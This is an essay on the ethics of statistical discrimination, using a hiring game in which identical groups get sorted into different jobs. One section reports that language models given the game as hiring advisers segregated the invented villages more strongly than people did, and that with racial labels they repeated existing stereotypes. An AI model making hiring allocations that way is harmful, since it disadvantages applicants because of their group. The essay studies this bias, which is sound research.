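# Can sorting identical groups be unjust? Exploration, bias and the ethics of statistical discrimination

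## The question, and a hiring game that poses it

Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to what one believes about their group, because membership of the group is taken as evidence about the person. Examples include an insurer who charges young drivers more than experienced ones and an employer who will not hire women of childbearing age because they may take maternity leave. Both examples come from *Statistical Discrimination* (Lever, 2016), a short philosophical essay. Economists usually credit Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow with starting the study of the practice in the early 1970s. Several philosophers who have since written about it see little wrong with it, as long as the statistics are sound and the person using them bears the group no ill will.

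Those discussions mostly assume that the groups differ. Young drivers, for example, do have more accidents. A case is harder to judge when the groups do not differ and the chooser learns about them only by picking people and watching how they perform, yet ends up giving each group a different kind of position. If the chooser is unprejudiced, reasons well from the evidence and loses nothing by the arrangement, it is hard to say whether anyone has a complaint, or who. Psychologists have built a small hiring game that produces this situation.

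### The rules of the game

In the game from *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025), an online participant advises the mayor of Toma City, an invented town of about 100,000 people. The residents belong to four groups, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, each named after its ancestral village. Forty jobs open one at a time, drawn from twenty occupations that range from doctor and lawyer to childcare aide and janitor. For each job, the participant recommends a member of one group and immediately learns whether the choice was a good one. According to the paper's supplement, a good fit earns one point, worth one cent on top of a base payment of three dollars, and a bad fit earns nothing.

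Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, which includes the full instructions. Every round brings "a new Tufa, Aima, Reku, and Weki", so the adviser never meets the same applicant twice. The adviser sees no references or exam results, only each applicant's village.

The adviser does not know, and cannot tell from the instructions, that every candidate from every village succeeds at every job with probability 0.9. The expected score over forty rounds is therefore 0.9 × 40 = 36 points, whether the adviser hires only Tufas, takes the villages in turn or rolls a die. According to the instructions, jobs may require different kinds of skills, "just as in real life", so a sensible player might well suspect that the villages differ too.

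The researchers designed the game to exclude the usual explanations of bias. No participant belongs to any of the four groups, so players cannot be favoring their own. The groups are equally large, and the task is short enough to put little strain on memory. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) used an earlier Toma City game, in which players chose partners for a small business instead of workers for jobs. In the hiring version, players tend to hire people from different villages for different kinds of work.

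The adviser must use the same forty choices both to earn and to learn. Exploration means trying an option to learn about it, and exploitation means repeating the option that has done best so far. After two Tufa doctors have done well, recommending a third is exploitation and recommending a Weki is exploration. The Weki is the riskier choice because, as far as the adviser can tell, a Tufa would probably succeed and a Weki might not. The adviser also gets only selective feedback, learning how the people they choose perform but never how the people they reject would have performed. If an early Weki fails and the adviser stops choosing Wekis, they get no further evidence that could correct the bad impression. Real employers often have the same gap in their feedback.

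The city that results may be segregated, and it may also be stratified. Segregation is the concentration of different groups in different places or jobs. Stratification is segregation in which those places or jobs differ in pay, standing or power. Both are possible in Toma City because of how the researchers chose its jobs. They asked a hundred people to rate real occupations for status, competence and warmth, and kept twenty that fell into four clear clusters. Doctors and lawyers both rank high but differ in how trustworthy people think they are, so an adviser who sends Aimas into medicine and Tufas into law segregates the two groups with little stratification. Sending Aimas into medicine and Rekus into cleaning stratifies them.

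Wu and colleagues measure the sorting with what they call a stratification index. For each group they take the entropy of its distribution over the four classes of job, a measure of how evenly its members are spread, and subtract the average of these from the entropy of a perfectly even spread:

SI = H(even spread) − average over groups of H(the group's actual spread)

With four classes and logarithms to base 2, an even spread has an entropy of 2. The index is 0 if every group works equally in all four classes, and 2 if each group works in only one. Since the four classes are equally common in the game, the index also equals the number of bits of information that a worker's village gives about their class of job. Despite its name, the index measures segregation, so it would still be 2 in a fully sorted city where all four classes of work had the same pay and respect. Any claim that a sorted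 Toma City is stratified also depends on the fact that people rank the jobs.

### What "identical" can mean

Groups are identical if they do not differ in the quantity the chooser cares about, which here is success at work. This can be true in several ways, and whether a complaint makes sense may depend on which one applies.

Groups have the *same chance* when every candidate has the same probability of success, as in the game's random draws. Whether a given hire succeeds is luck. No applicant is better than any other, so a Weki whom the adviser passes over cannot claim to have been the better candidate.

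Groups have the *same spread* when individuals differ but each group contains the same mix. At one point, the supplement to *Costly Exploration* explains the 90% rate this way, saying that 36 of the forty available Tufas would succeed and four would not. An adviser who sees only applicants' villages could not tell this city from the same-chance city, since points arrive at the same average rate in both. But the difference is large for the applicants, because in a same-spread city the adviser may turn down a Weki who would have done well and hire a Tufa who does not, when a finer test could have told them apart. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda 2020) models a same-spread case. Workers vary in skill, the groups are symmetric at the outset, and firms have to learn from past hires how to read each group's exam results and letters of recommendation.

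Groups have the *same start* when they begin alike and then diverge because of how others treat them. An older line of economic theory, from Arrow to Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, studies such groups. Employers expect fewer qualified workers in one group and offer its members less. The members then have less to gain from training, so fewer of them train, and the employers' belief becomes true because they acted on it. Such a self-fulfilling belief cannot arise in Toma City, where the applicants are new each round and the 0.9 never changes. Where one does arise, it may be correct by the time anyone checks it, so any complaint has to be about how it became correct.

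### Whether the game contains discrimination

The adviser's reasoning doesn't involve dislike of any group. Economists use "taste discrimination" to mean acting on a personal aversion to a group. *You Are Not Worth the Risk* (Scholes, 2014) distinguishes statistical discrimination from it by motive and rationale. In Scholes's example, an employer has to cut twelve good applicants to five, notices that two of them smoke, and considers dropping both after reading that smokers are on average less productive. The employer may have nothing against smokers and just want a productive workforce. The distinction matters to economists because they had expected competition to hurt firms that act on an aversion, but firms can profit from statistical discrimination, so competition may sustain it.

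Scholes defines statistical discrimination by a characteristic "reliably correlated" with performance. In Toma City no such correlation exists, and the adviser only believes in one because of a few hires, so the adviser would not be statistically discriminating under this definition. It seems better to define the practice by whether the chooser treats group membership as evidence. Economists do use the term that broadly. Komiyama and Noda apply it to rational, unprejudiced firms that misjudge one group because they have too little data.

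Whether this is discrimination in the philosophers' sense is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition: an act is discriminatory against someone if and only if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have. Suppose the adviser has settled on Tufas as doctors and turns down a Weki for the next medical post. Three of the four applicants lose out in every round under any rule, so losing the job proves little by itself. The relevant comparison is with the same applicant as a Tufa, who would have got the post given the adviser's habit. The encyclopedia distinguishes local disadvantage, a setback in one respect, from global disadvantage, a setback overall. On the view it describes, local disadvantage is enough, so it does not matter if the Weki later finds better work.

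Philosophers disagree about what "because of" means. Some hold that the trait must be among the chooser's reasons, others that it must causally explain the outcome. Once the adviser has a record to go on, both conditions are met, and neither requires hostility, since a descriptive belief about Wekis is enough. The two readings give different answers only at the start, when the adviser has no evidence and picks a village for no reason. The village then explains who gets the job, but it is not among the adviser's reasons.

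The remaining question is which traits count. On an unrestricted view, any trait does, even birth in a hospital with pink walls, and the game is then full of discrimination. Others require the trait to be socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people treat one another across many spheres of life. Race, sex and religion meet this requirement, unlike eye colour and star signs. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presented the requirement as part of the standard accounts. The four villages plainly fail it at the start of the game, because the player learned their names only a few minutes ago and the cover story mentions no custom based on them.

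Village membership might eventually become salient. After forty rounds of sorting it matters only in employment, which is not enough. But work affects income, neighbourhood and who meets whom, and if residents came to expect Rekus to be cleaners, being a Reku could begin to matter at the bank and in the classroom too. An adviser might then make the same choice in the tenth year as in the first week, for the same reasons, and only the later choice would count as discrimination under the salience test. A defender of the test can accept that result, since the early choices joined no existing pattern. But the test then leaves out the choices that created the pattern, which are the ones at issue in Toma City.

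We can ask whether the adviser acts wrongly without first settling whether the adviser discriminates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an act can be discriminatory in the generic sense and still be permissible. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, agrees that discrimination in the generic sense is not wrongful, and looks for the wrong in the treatment of socially salient groups. The main accounts explain that wrong by appeal to harm, disrespect or unequal social relations. The adviser could also act wrongly without discriminating. A teacher who marked down every pupil in the back row would wrong them, though sitting at the back is not a socially salient trait.

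### The harmlessness argument and its opposite

Much of the existing literature favours the adviser. Larry Alexander, as Scholes reports, considers the use of proxies intrinsically benign unless it is a front for hostile bias, and Frederick Schauer defends group generalisations in a good deal of law and public policy. Lever credits Lippert-Rasmussen with the view that there is nothing obviously wrong in relying on statistics when finer-grained evidence is unavailable or too hard to get, which describes the adviser's position well. (Scholes and Lever both doubt that the practice is so innocent.) The psychologists add that the adviser's conduct makes sense. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths call it "locally adaptive", because people learn only as much about each group as they need in order to find one that rewards them. From these materials one can assemble what may be called the harmlessness argument.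 It is a reconstruction, and none of these writers defends the whole of it:

1. The chooser's beliefs about the groups are accurate.
2. Given those beliefs, the chooser's policy is locally optimal: it is the best policy for the chooser's own goal, given what the chooser now believes.
3. A locally optimal policy under accurate beliefs harms no one.
4. What harms no one is not unjust.

It follows that the policy, and the sorted city it produces, involve no injustice.

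Each premise has some support in Toma City. An adviser who has seen eight of nine Tufa doctors succeed correctly believes that Tufas make good doctors. No other policy has a higher expected score than 36. The city has forty jobs to fill whatever the adviser does, so one applicant's loss is another's gain, and the mayor gets equally good workers either way. The last premise rests on the idea that an injustice needs a victim. The premise about harm needs a tacit restriction, since a burglar with accurate beliefs about which houses are empty may also follow a locally optimal policy. It can hold only for choosers with an innocent goal, as filling jobs well presumably is. With that restriction the argument is valid, and anyone who thinks the sorted city is unjust has to reject at least one premise or show that the adviser does not meet the restriction.

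Bai and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their own game. In their view, the choices that serve the adviser harm society, and reward-maximising decision-makers may create unjust systems without any prejudice or mental shortcoming. Their general claim is that self-reinforcing choices can entrench an unjust inequality between groups that do not differ. Experiments and models can support the causal part of this claim. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, for instance, Gao and Bai (2025) report that choosers who pool what they learn concentrate their hiring on a few groups even when all are equally productive.

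The claim of injustice needs a different kind of support. Komiyama and Noda call the lasting underestimation of a group both unfair and inefficient, but the inefficiency comes from their same-spread assumption, under which firms overlook skilled workers in the group they underestimate. Where everyone has the same chance, there are no overlooked talents, so the case for unfairness can't rely on inefficiency. Inequality without an underlying difference is not enough to establish unfairness either. If four equally able friends draw straws for four unequal jobs, few people would call the result unjust. In Toma City, though, the luck of the first few rounds can settle the prospects of applicants who arrive much later and took no part in those rounds.

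## How reward-seeking choices sort identical groups

How much those first few rounds affect later choices depends on how the adviser balances learning about the villages against earning rewards. The standard model of that balance is the multi-armed bandit, named after an old slot machine, the one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with hidden rates of reward, and every coin spent testing one machine could have gone into the best one found so far. In Toma City the four villages are the machines, and all have the same rate of reward.

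### Thompson sampling, one pick at a time

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, model the chooser with Thompson sampling, a rule from a 1933 paper by William Thompson. Under this rule, the probability of picking an option equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best one. They use the rule because it provably performs well over long runs and because people's choices in earlier experiments resembled it.

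Suppose for now that Toma City has only one kind of job. The adviser has no single estimate of how often Tufas succeed. They have a belief about every possible success rate between 0 and 1, some rates seeming likelier than others, and a beta distribution describes that belief. It is a curve with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Each village starts with beta(1, 1), which is flat: every rate seems equally likely, and the mean is 0.5. A success adds 1 to a and a failure adds 1 to b, so the curve moves towards the observed rate and narrows as evidence comes in. Each round has three steps:

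1. The adviser draws one number at random from each village's curve.
2. They recommend the applicant whose village has the highest number.
3. They see how that applicant does and update that village's curve. The other three curves stay as they were.

In the first round the curves are the same, so each village has a chance of 1/4. Say a Tufa gets the job and does well. The Tufa curve becomes beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67, while the other villages stay at 0.5. The Tufas now have the best chance of the next job too, and we can work out exactly how good it is. If k Tufas have succeeded, none has failed and nobody has tried the other villages, the height of the Tufa curve at x is (k + 1)xᵏ. The chance that the other three draws all fall below x is x³. Therefore

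P(Tufa next) = ∫₀¹ (k + 1)xᵏ · x³ dx = (k + 1)/(k + 4)

The chance that a village gets the next job is 1/4 before anyone has had a job, 2/5 after one success by its workers, 1/2 after two, and 11/14 (79%) after ten. By then, each of the other three villages has a 1/14 chance.

As long as nobody has failed, the formula works like a raffle. Each village starts with one ticket and gets another for every success, and the adviser draws a ticket to decide who gets the next job. In a city where everyone succeeded at everything, Thompson sampling would be exactly this raffle, which probability theorists call a Pólya urn. After forty rounds, every possible division of the jobs among the four villages is equally likely, so ten jobs each is no more probable than all forty going to the Tufas. On average, the most-hired village gets about 21 jobs and the others get 11, 6 and 2, with chance alone determining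 which village comes first.

In Toma City about four hires in forty fail, and a failure cuts a newcomer's chance of the next job by a larger proportion than a favourite's. If the first hire is a Weki who fails, the Wekis' chance of the next job falls from 25% to 10%. If a Tufa fails after ten Tufa successes, with the other villages still untried, the Tufas' chance falls from 79% to 63%. An early lead therefore protects a village against later bad luck. It protects less where success is rare, because the favourite fails often enough that the adviser keeps trying other villages.

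The flat starting belief also matters because it amounts to expecting only half of all applicants to succeed, which makes a village that does well at once look exceptional. Suppose an adviser instead expected nine in ten applicants from every village to succeed, say with beta(9, 1) for each village. After ten Tufa successes, this adviser would pick another Tufa with a probability of 41%, compared with 79% for the adviser with flat beliefs. So part of the sorting comes from underestimating the villages that the adviser has not tried.

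The game is also short, at forty rounds. If a long record has convinced the adviser that Tufas succeed exactly 90% of the time, a draw from a flat curve still exceeds 0.9 one time in ten, so one of three untried villages gets a trial in about 27% of rounds. Under Thompson sampling, a village is therefore unlikely to stay untried for long, but avoidance after a failure can last much longer.

### The adviser who never explores, and the hot stove

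An adviser who never explores always recommends the village with the highest average so far and breaks ties at random. After one Tufa success, they compare 0.67 for Tufa with 0.5 for the other villages and choose another Tufa. They will consider anyone else only if Tufa failures catch up with Tufa successes. At a success rate of 0.9, the chance that this ever happens is one in five, including the cases where the first Tufa fails. Four times in five, therefore, all forty jobs go to the village that got the first one.

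A Thompson sampler chooses the villages that are behind more often than this adviser does. This exploration weakens the sorting but does not remove it, because the sampler explores less and less as the favoured village's record grows.

Bad first experiences produce a related pattern called the "hot stove" effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Bai and colleagues trace the idea to Jerker Denrell and James March, and cite distrust as an example. Someone who wrongly believes that others can't be trusted avoids them, and so never discovers the mistake.

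Thompson samplers show this effect too. Suppose that ten Tufas have succeeded, one Weki has failed, and nobody has tried an Aima or a Reku. The chance that the next pick is an Aima is about 1 in 13, and the same is true for a Reku, but the chance for a Weki is 1 in 105. The adviser could easily finish the game without hiring a second Weki, even though that Weki would have had a 90% chance of doing well. An unlucky start tends to have a more lasting effect on the adviser's opinion than a lucky one, because a village that looks better than it is gets more jobs, and its record then drifts back towards the truth.

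The mechanism that Bai and colleagues study does not require a bad experience. In the raffle above, nobody fails, yet one village still tends to end up with half the jobs. An adviser may pass over a Weki whose village has a poor record or no record. The second case is the purer form of the problem, because the adviser has nothing against Wekis and has just done well with someone else.

### What people did

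Bai and colleagues first tested Thompson sampling in a computer simulation. Fifty simulated players with flat starting beliefs each made forty choices among four groups, all with a success rate of 0.9. They concentrated on one group and came to rate it above the others, even though the groups were identical, as they are in Toma City. Simulated players who picked at random spread their choices evenly and judged the groups more accurately. When the groups' success rates were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, Thompson sampling led players to the best group, as it is designed to.

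The psychologists then tested people on the small-business version of the Toma City game. Experiment 1 had 399 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in eight versions of the game. In the main comparison, 55 people chose their own helpers and 45 watched a program pick at random, ten times from each group. At the end, everyone estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would earn them a point, and the right answer was always 90.

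Experiment 2 had 2,005 participants and added two conditions to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of what people see. In one, people watched a replay of another player's picks and results. In the other, they watched the same picks in the same order, but with the results shuffled. The table lists the groups from most to least favoured.

| Who picked the helpers | Average picks per group | Estimated successes out of 100 |
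|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the participant | 22, 10, 7, 5 | 86, 67, 57, 42 |
| Experiment 1: a random program | 10 each | 93, 88, 83, 76 |
| Experiment 2: the participant | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 84, 72, 62, 52 |
| Experiment 2: another player, true results | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 89, 75, 65, 54 |
| Experiment 2: another player, shuffled results | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 91, 79, 70, 59 |
| Experiment 2: a random program | 10 each | 90, 84, 77, 68 |

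(The published averages for free choice add up to 44 in both experiments, although each player made forty picks, so some of them must be a little too high. One possible reason is that players who never picked a group dropped out of that group's average.)

People who chose for themselves gave about half their picks to one group, close to the share expected from the raffle, and came to think the groups differed. The more a player concentrated on one group, the further apart their estimates of the groups tended to be.

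In Experiment 1, estimates also spread out among people who saw random picks, from 93 down to 76. Most of this spread probably comes from ranking. These participants saw every group equally often, so the groups could be ranked only by each person's own estimates. Ranking each person's four estimates before averaging makes the averages fall from first to last even when the differences are due to chance. Such differences are common, since ten helpers with a 90% success rate will often produce eight or ten successes instead of nine. If everyone had reported the rates they saw, the ranked averages would have been about 98, 94, 88 and 80, which is a gap of 18 points between top and bottom, compared with the actual gap of 17.

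Luck and ranking alone would produce some gap between estimates, so free choice should be judged against that baseline. In Experiment 1, free choosers' estimates were 44 points apart, far more than the baseline. In Experiment 2, they were 32 points apart, compared with 22 among people who saw random picks. The effect on choices was about as strong in the large experiment as in the small one, but the effect on beliefs was less than half as strong in the large experiment by the usual standardised measure. We can therefore be more confident that people sort the groups than that they form strong opinions about them.

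The replays show that an uneven sample is enough to bias people, even when they had no control over how it was collected. People who only watched someone else's picks and results ended up with estimates slightly further apart than those who did the choosing, which Bai and colleagues had not expected. The mayor could form the same impressions from the adviser's records without having hired anyone.

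The shuffled replays are harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues predicted that shuffling would weaken the bias, since in their model each result shapes the next choice, and it did. They suggest that seeing the rewards, not just the choices, may be a key part of the mechanism. But the reduction was small. The average standard deviation of each person's estimates was 14.3 with true results, 12.8 with shuffled results and 8.8 with random picks, so most of the extra spread over random picks remained when the results no longer matched the picks. People seem to think less of a group just because they have seen little of it. A Thompson sampler with flat beliefs does this too, since its estimate for an unfamiliar group stays close to 50.

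Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Experiment 1 people put the least-favoured group at 42, below the 50 that a flat belief assigns to a stranger. Some had presumably dropped that group after an early failure, as the hot stove effect predicts. Others may have taken their own neglect of a group as a sign that something was wrong with it, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether they did.

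The game differs from most hiring because its groups are invented. Some participants in Experiment 1 heard a stereotype before they began, for instance that Rekus were wealthy and very generous to their neighbours. When the groups were identical, these participants' estimates ended up even further apart. An adviser in a real city would usually start with such beliefs, which would make it hard to tell how much of the later sorting came from exploration.

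### From one favourite to a division of labour

With a single kind of job, one village becomes the favourite and the other three get less. In the hiring game, the four villages tend to end up in different occupations instead. This pattern also requires generalisation between similar jobs, which *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* adds. Its model is a contextual bandit, in which the chance of success may depend on the features of the job as well as on the group. The simulated adviser still uses Thompson sampling, but it now estimates how each group's chance of success varies with the competence and trustworthiness that a job demands.

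In their illustration, everyone in a city is equally good at every job. A manager hires a member of the blue group as a garbage collector, and the hire works out. The manager then hires a Blue as a doctor and happens to get one of the rare people who fail. Next the manager needs a veterinarian. Having no experience of veterinarians but thinking of them as similar to doctors, the manager hires a Yellow, who does well. After only two successes and one failure, Blues look suited to collecting garbage and Yellows to medicine.

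Generalising across occupations saves the manager a lot of trial and error, because they don't have to learn about each of the twenty separately. It also means that a single result affects several occupations, so a Blue doctor who performs badly counts against Blue veterinarians, psychiatrists and professors.

The experiment had 1,310 online participants across its conditions. Those who made their own hiring choices distributed the jobs much less evenly than those who watched the mayor hire at random. They also kept sorting when asked about imaginary future applicants. One participant gave most of the high-status, high-trust jobs to Aimas, the high-status, low-trust jobs to Tufas, the low-status, high-trust jobs to Wekis and the rest to Rekus. Afterwards this person described Aimas as warm and competent, Tufas as competent but cold, Wekis as warm but incompetent, and Rekus as neither. Others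 found that Rekus made good custodians, then hired them as cashiers and dishwashers without having seen a Reku do either job.

The Rekus in this example did not end up in low-ranking work through any failure of their own. One Reku cleaned well, and the adviser responded by giving the village more cleaning jobs. A good record can confine a group as effectively as a bad one if people treat it as a reason to offer more of the same work. Counting jobs may also miss the problem, since every village could get ten of the forty jobs while people from one village worked only as janitors and dishwashers.

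The stereotypes have two dimensions because the jobs in the game differ in both status and trust. A village can therefore acquire a reputation that is flattering in one respect and damaging in the other. The psychologists expect that if jobs differed only in how good or bad they were, people would think of groups only as better or worse.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real employers. The psychologists warn that online workers may not represent the people who make hiring decisions, and they suggest tests with managers, university administrators and immigration officers. Participants also varied a great deal. The tidy sorter described above was not typical, and some participants behaved quite unlike the simulated adviser. The psychologists use the model to show that experience-based choice is enough to sort the groups, not to describe what goes on in people's heads. The comparison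 with random hiring supports that claim for many people in this game.

### Language models as hiring advisers

Wu and colleagues gave the hiring game to sixteen language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash (1.5, 2.0 and 2.5), five Llama models from Meta, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek-R1. Two of these, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers told the other fourteen to answer directly in some games and to reason first in others. They ran thirty games of forty rounds for each combination of model and instruction. They gave an oral presentation of the work in July 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

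The stratification index runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete separation. Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because about ten hires per village rarely fall evenly into the four classes of job. If every village had three-quarters of its jobs in one class and the rest spread evenly over the other three, the index would be 0.79. With nine-tenths in one class, it would be 1.37.

The 200 human players from *Costly Exploration* scored 0.84 on the index. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to the human score, with 0.89 when it reasoned first. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.79 with direct answers and o3 reached 1.83, which is close to complete separation. Asking a model to reason first usually lowered the index a little, but often by no more than chance could explain. Lower success rates, more information about applicants and a bonus for diverse hiring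 all reduced sorting in at least some models.

A high score shows that the models gave different villages different kinds of work, but the index does not measure how many jobs each village received. If Tufas got all forty jobs, they would be spread evenly over the four classes and the index would be 0, even though the other villages would have no work.

Scores as high as 1.8 are also difficult to explain by early luck alone. An adviser who treats the four classes as separate games, and in each one sticks with the first village that succeeds, will often choose the same village for two classes by coincidence. All four classes will go to different villages in only 24 of 256 equally likely cases, or about 9%, and the average index will be well below 1.8. The strongest sorters seem to have looked for a different village for each class. They may have taken the instructions' remark about different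 skills as a hint, or they may have wrongly treated a Tufa's success in law as evidence that Tufas are unsuited to other work.

Within each family of models, the newer and larger ones sorted more. When the models answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. The models that sorted most also tended to do well on BBQ, a standard test of whether a model gives stereotyped answers to single questions, so a developer who relied on BBQ would have expected the opposite result. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, quotes the researchers' explanation that better models "draw more precise inferences about past outcomes" while weaker ones choose more or less randomly. That may explain why the weaker models looked fair, since choosing without regard to evidence does not sort groups either. All sixteen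 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not measure how current models behave, though the trend gives no reason to expect less sorting.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models favoured particular villages before the game began. They compared the jobs each village got in different games, on a scale where 0 means the same pattern every time and higher values mean more variation. The leading models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a village whose members became doctors in one game could well supply the janitors in the next. They also asked five models for 400 separate recommendations each, with no history to learn from. The index for these recommendations ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, below the 0.25 for random hiring, so they concluded that the models had no initial preference.

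That last comparison is too lenient. Random hiring scores 0.25 over forty hires because the numbers are small, and over 400 evenly divided hires it would score only about 0.02. The 0.23 came from Claude Sonnet 4 with direct answers, and that combination also varied least from game to game, at 0.30. The model probably began with some idea of which village suited which work, so chance successes can't explain all of its sorting. The evidence that models learned their favourites during the game is stronger for most of the others.

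The sorting did not depend on the points or on the hiring scenario. Leading models had an average index of 1.13 when they placed refugees in Canadian cities and could earn no points, and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military branches.

The changing favourites limit what we can conclude about a whole society from any of these experiments. If a hundred employers each develop their own favourites by chance, Tufas will be doctors in one firm and cleaners in another, and much of the sorting will cancel out across the city. An individual Tufa may still lose a job because of their village, but Tufas as a group will not be concentrated in one kind of work. For that to happen, something has to lead employers to favour the same groups for the same jobs. One adviser might fill most of the posts, as in the game, or employers might share their records, as the choosers in Gao and Bai's study did.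 Using the same language model would not be enough if it started afresh in every firm with no leanings of its own.

Wu and colleagues replaced the villages with the labels White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and the invented town's jobs with jobs that Americans associate with those groups. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted heavily, with scores between 1.21 and 1.52, but the pattern varied much less from game to game (0.14 to 0.30). The models were mostly repeating stereotypes they already had. A hundred firms using such a model would tend to make the same assignments, and each firm's experience would give it little reason to change them, since most of the people it hired would do well.

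## What accurate beliefs are when only the chosen are observed

An employer whose hires mostly do well can defend how they choose by saying that their beliefs about applicants have turned out to be accurate. The first premise of the harmlessness argument relies on this defence, but "accurate" can mean at least three things. A belief can be well supported by the chooser's evidence, true of every group and not just the favourite, or true because people acted on it. An adviser in Toma City can hold a well-supported belief that is false. In the labour markets that economists have modelled since the 1970s, employers can hold beliefs that are both well supported and true, but that would be false if the employers had believed something else.

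### An estimate for a village that nobody has tried

Suppose an adviser with flat starting beliefs has hired 21 Tufas as doctors, and 20 of them did well. The adviser's belief about Tufas is now beta(21, 2), with a mean of 21/23, or about 0.91, which is very close to the true rate of 0.9. No Weki has been hired as a doctor, so the adviser's belief about Wekis is still beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5, although their true rate is also 0.9.

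The adviser has updated correctly on every result. Checking their past predictions wouldn't reveal a problem either, because only their predictions about Tufas can be checked.

An estimate of 0.5 can rest on a lot of evidence or none. An adviser who has hired 100 Wekis and seen 50 of them succeed also estimates 0.5, but can be fairly sure that the true rate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. For the adviser who has never hired a Weki, the rate could be almost anything. If each then hires a Weki who succeeds, the inexperienced adviser's estimate rises to 0.67, while the experienced adviser's rises only to 0.505.

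For the inexperienced adviser, then, 0.5 expresses ignorance. *Stereotyping as Discrimination* (Beeghly 2021) defines stereotyping a group as characterising it as a collective entity. "I don't know how Wekis would do as doctors" doesn't characterise Wekis, but "half of all Wekis fail as doctors" does. The first easily turns into the second. If the adviser sends the mayor a list with Tufas at 91% and Wekis at 50%, without the number of hires behind each figure, the mayor will probably read both as findings. Participants in the Toma City experiments also had to give a single number for each group, so their low estimates for neglected groups may be partly guesses and partly stereotypes.

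An adviser who remembers the difference still isn't neutral. Their beliefs imply a 91% probability that Tufas are better doctors than Wekis, although the adviser has never seen a Weki doctor. (If the Tufa rate is t, a flat belief implies a 1 − t chance that the Weki rate is higher, which averages 2/23.) Much of that confidence comes from the flat starting belief. An adviser who began with the more optimistic beta(9, 1) for every village would put the probability at 59% after the same 21 results.

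The results for Tufas may also be evidence about Wekis. If 20 of 21 Tufas do well as doctors, a possible explanation is that most people would do well in the job, and an adviser who takes this possibility seriously should raise their estimate for every village. The simulated adviser with four separate curves can't do this, because the model treats the villages as unrelated. So 0.5 may not be the estimate that the evidence best supports.

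The different meanings matter because the harmlessness argument uses "accurate" in both of its premises. The first is that the chooser's beliefs are accurate, and the second is that a locally optimal policy under accurate beliefs harms no one. If "accurate" means "well supported", a careful adviser can satisfy the first premise, but the second becomes hard to accept. A doctor can have excellent evidence for prescribing a drug that then injures the patient, and although the evidence may excuse the doctor, the patient is still injured. If "accurate" means "true of every group", an adviser who puts a Weki's chance of success at 0.5 doesn't satisfy the first premise. An adviser who did would know that all four villages succeed 90% of the time, and would have no evidence-based reason to prefer a Tufa.

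### Beliefs that employers make true

Wekis in Toma City are equally capable whatever the adviser thinks of them. Real people often respond to others' expectations, which can make a false belief come true. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, credit Kenneth Arrow with showing in 1973 that this can happen between employers and workers even when the groups start out alike. In Arrow's model, employers end up paying minority workers less for the same work. Coate and Loury assume equal pay, since unequal pay is illegal and fairly easy to detect, and ask who gets the better jobs.

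Workers in the model belong to group W or group B. Everyone can do the ordinary job, but only people who have trained can do the demanding one, which everyone wants. Training costs some people more than others, and the range of costs is the same in both groups. Employers can't see who has trained, only each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test.

In one of Coate and Loury's examples, the demanding job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A trained worker passes the test 70% of the time, an untrained worker fails it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Employers therefore give the job to everyone who passes and nobody who fails, and only have to decide what to do about unclear results. If they gain 2 from each trained worker in the job and lose 3 from each untrained one, they break even when 60% of the workers with unclear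 results have trained.

Suppose employers believe that 56% of Ws and 49% of Bs have trained. They then infer that, among workers with unclear results, 66% of Ws and only 59% of Bs have trained. They therefore give the job to Ws with unclear results but not to such Bs. Workers know this when they decide whether to train.

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe has trained | 56% | 49% |
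| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 70% |
| Value of training to a worker | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Share that actually trains | 56% | 49% |
| Share that gets the demanding job | 65% | 34% |

Workers train if it is worth it to them, and their choices make the employers' beliefs exactly right. A gap of seven percentage points in training rates leads to a gap of about thirty points in the share of each group that gets the demanding job. Employers reject some trained Bs but give the job to untrained Ws with the same test result. If employers instead believed that 56% of Bs had trained, they would accept Bs with unclear results, 56% of Bs would train, and that belief would be right too.

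An employer who understands all this still can't fix it alone. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one lenient employer among many gives Bs almost no extra reason to train. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to step in. A single employer with its own long-term workforce is in a better position, because it could test its belief about a group by trying different promotion standards.

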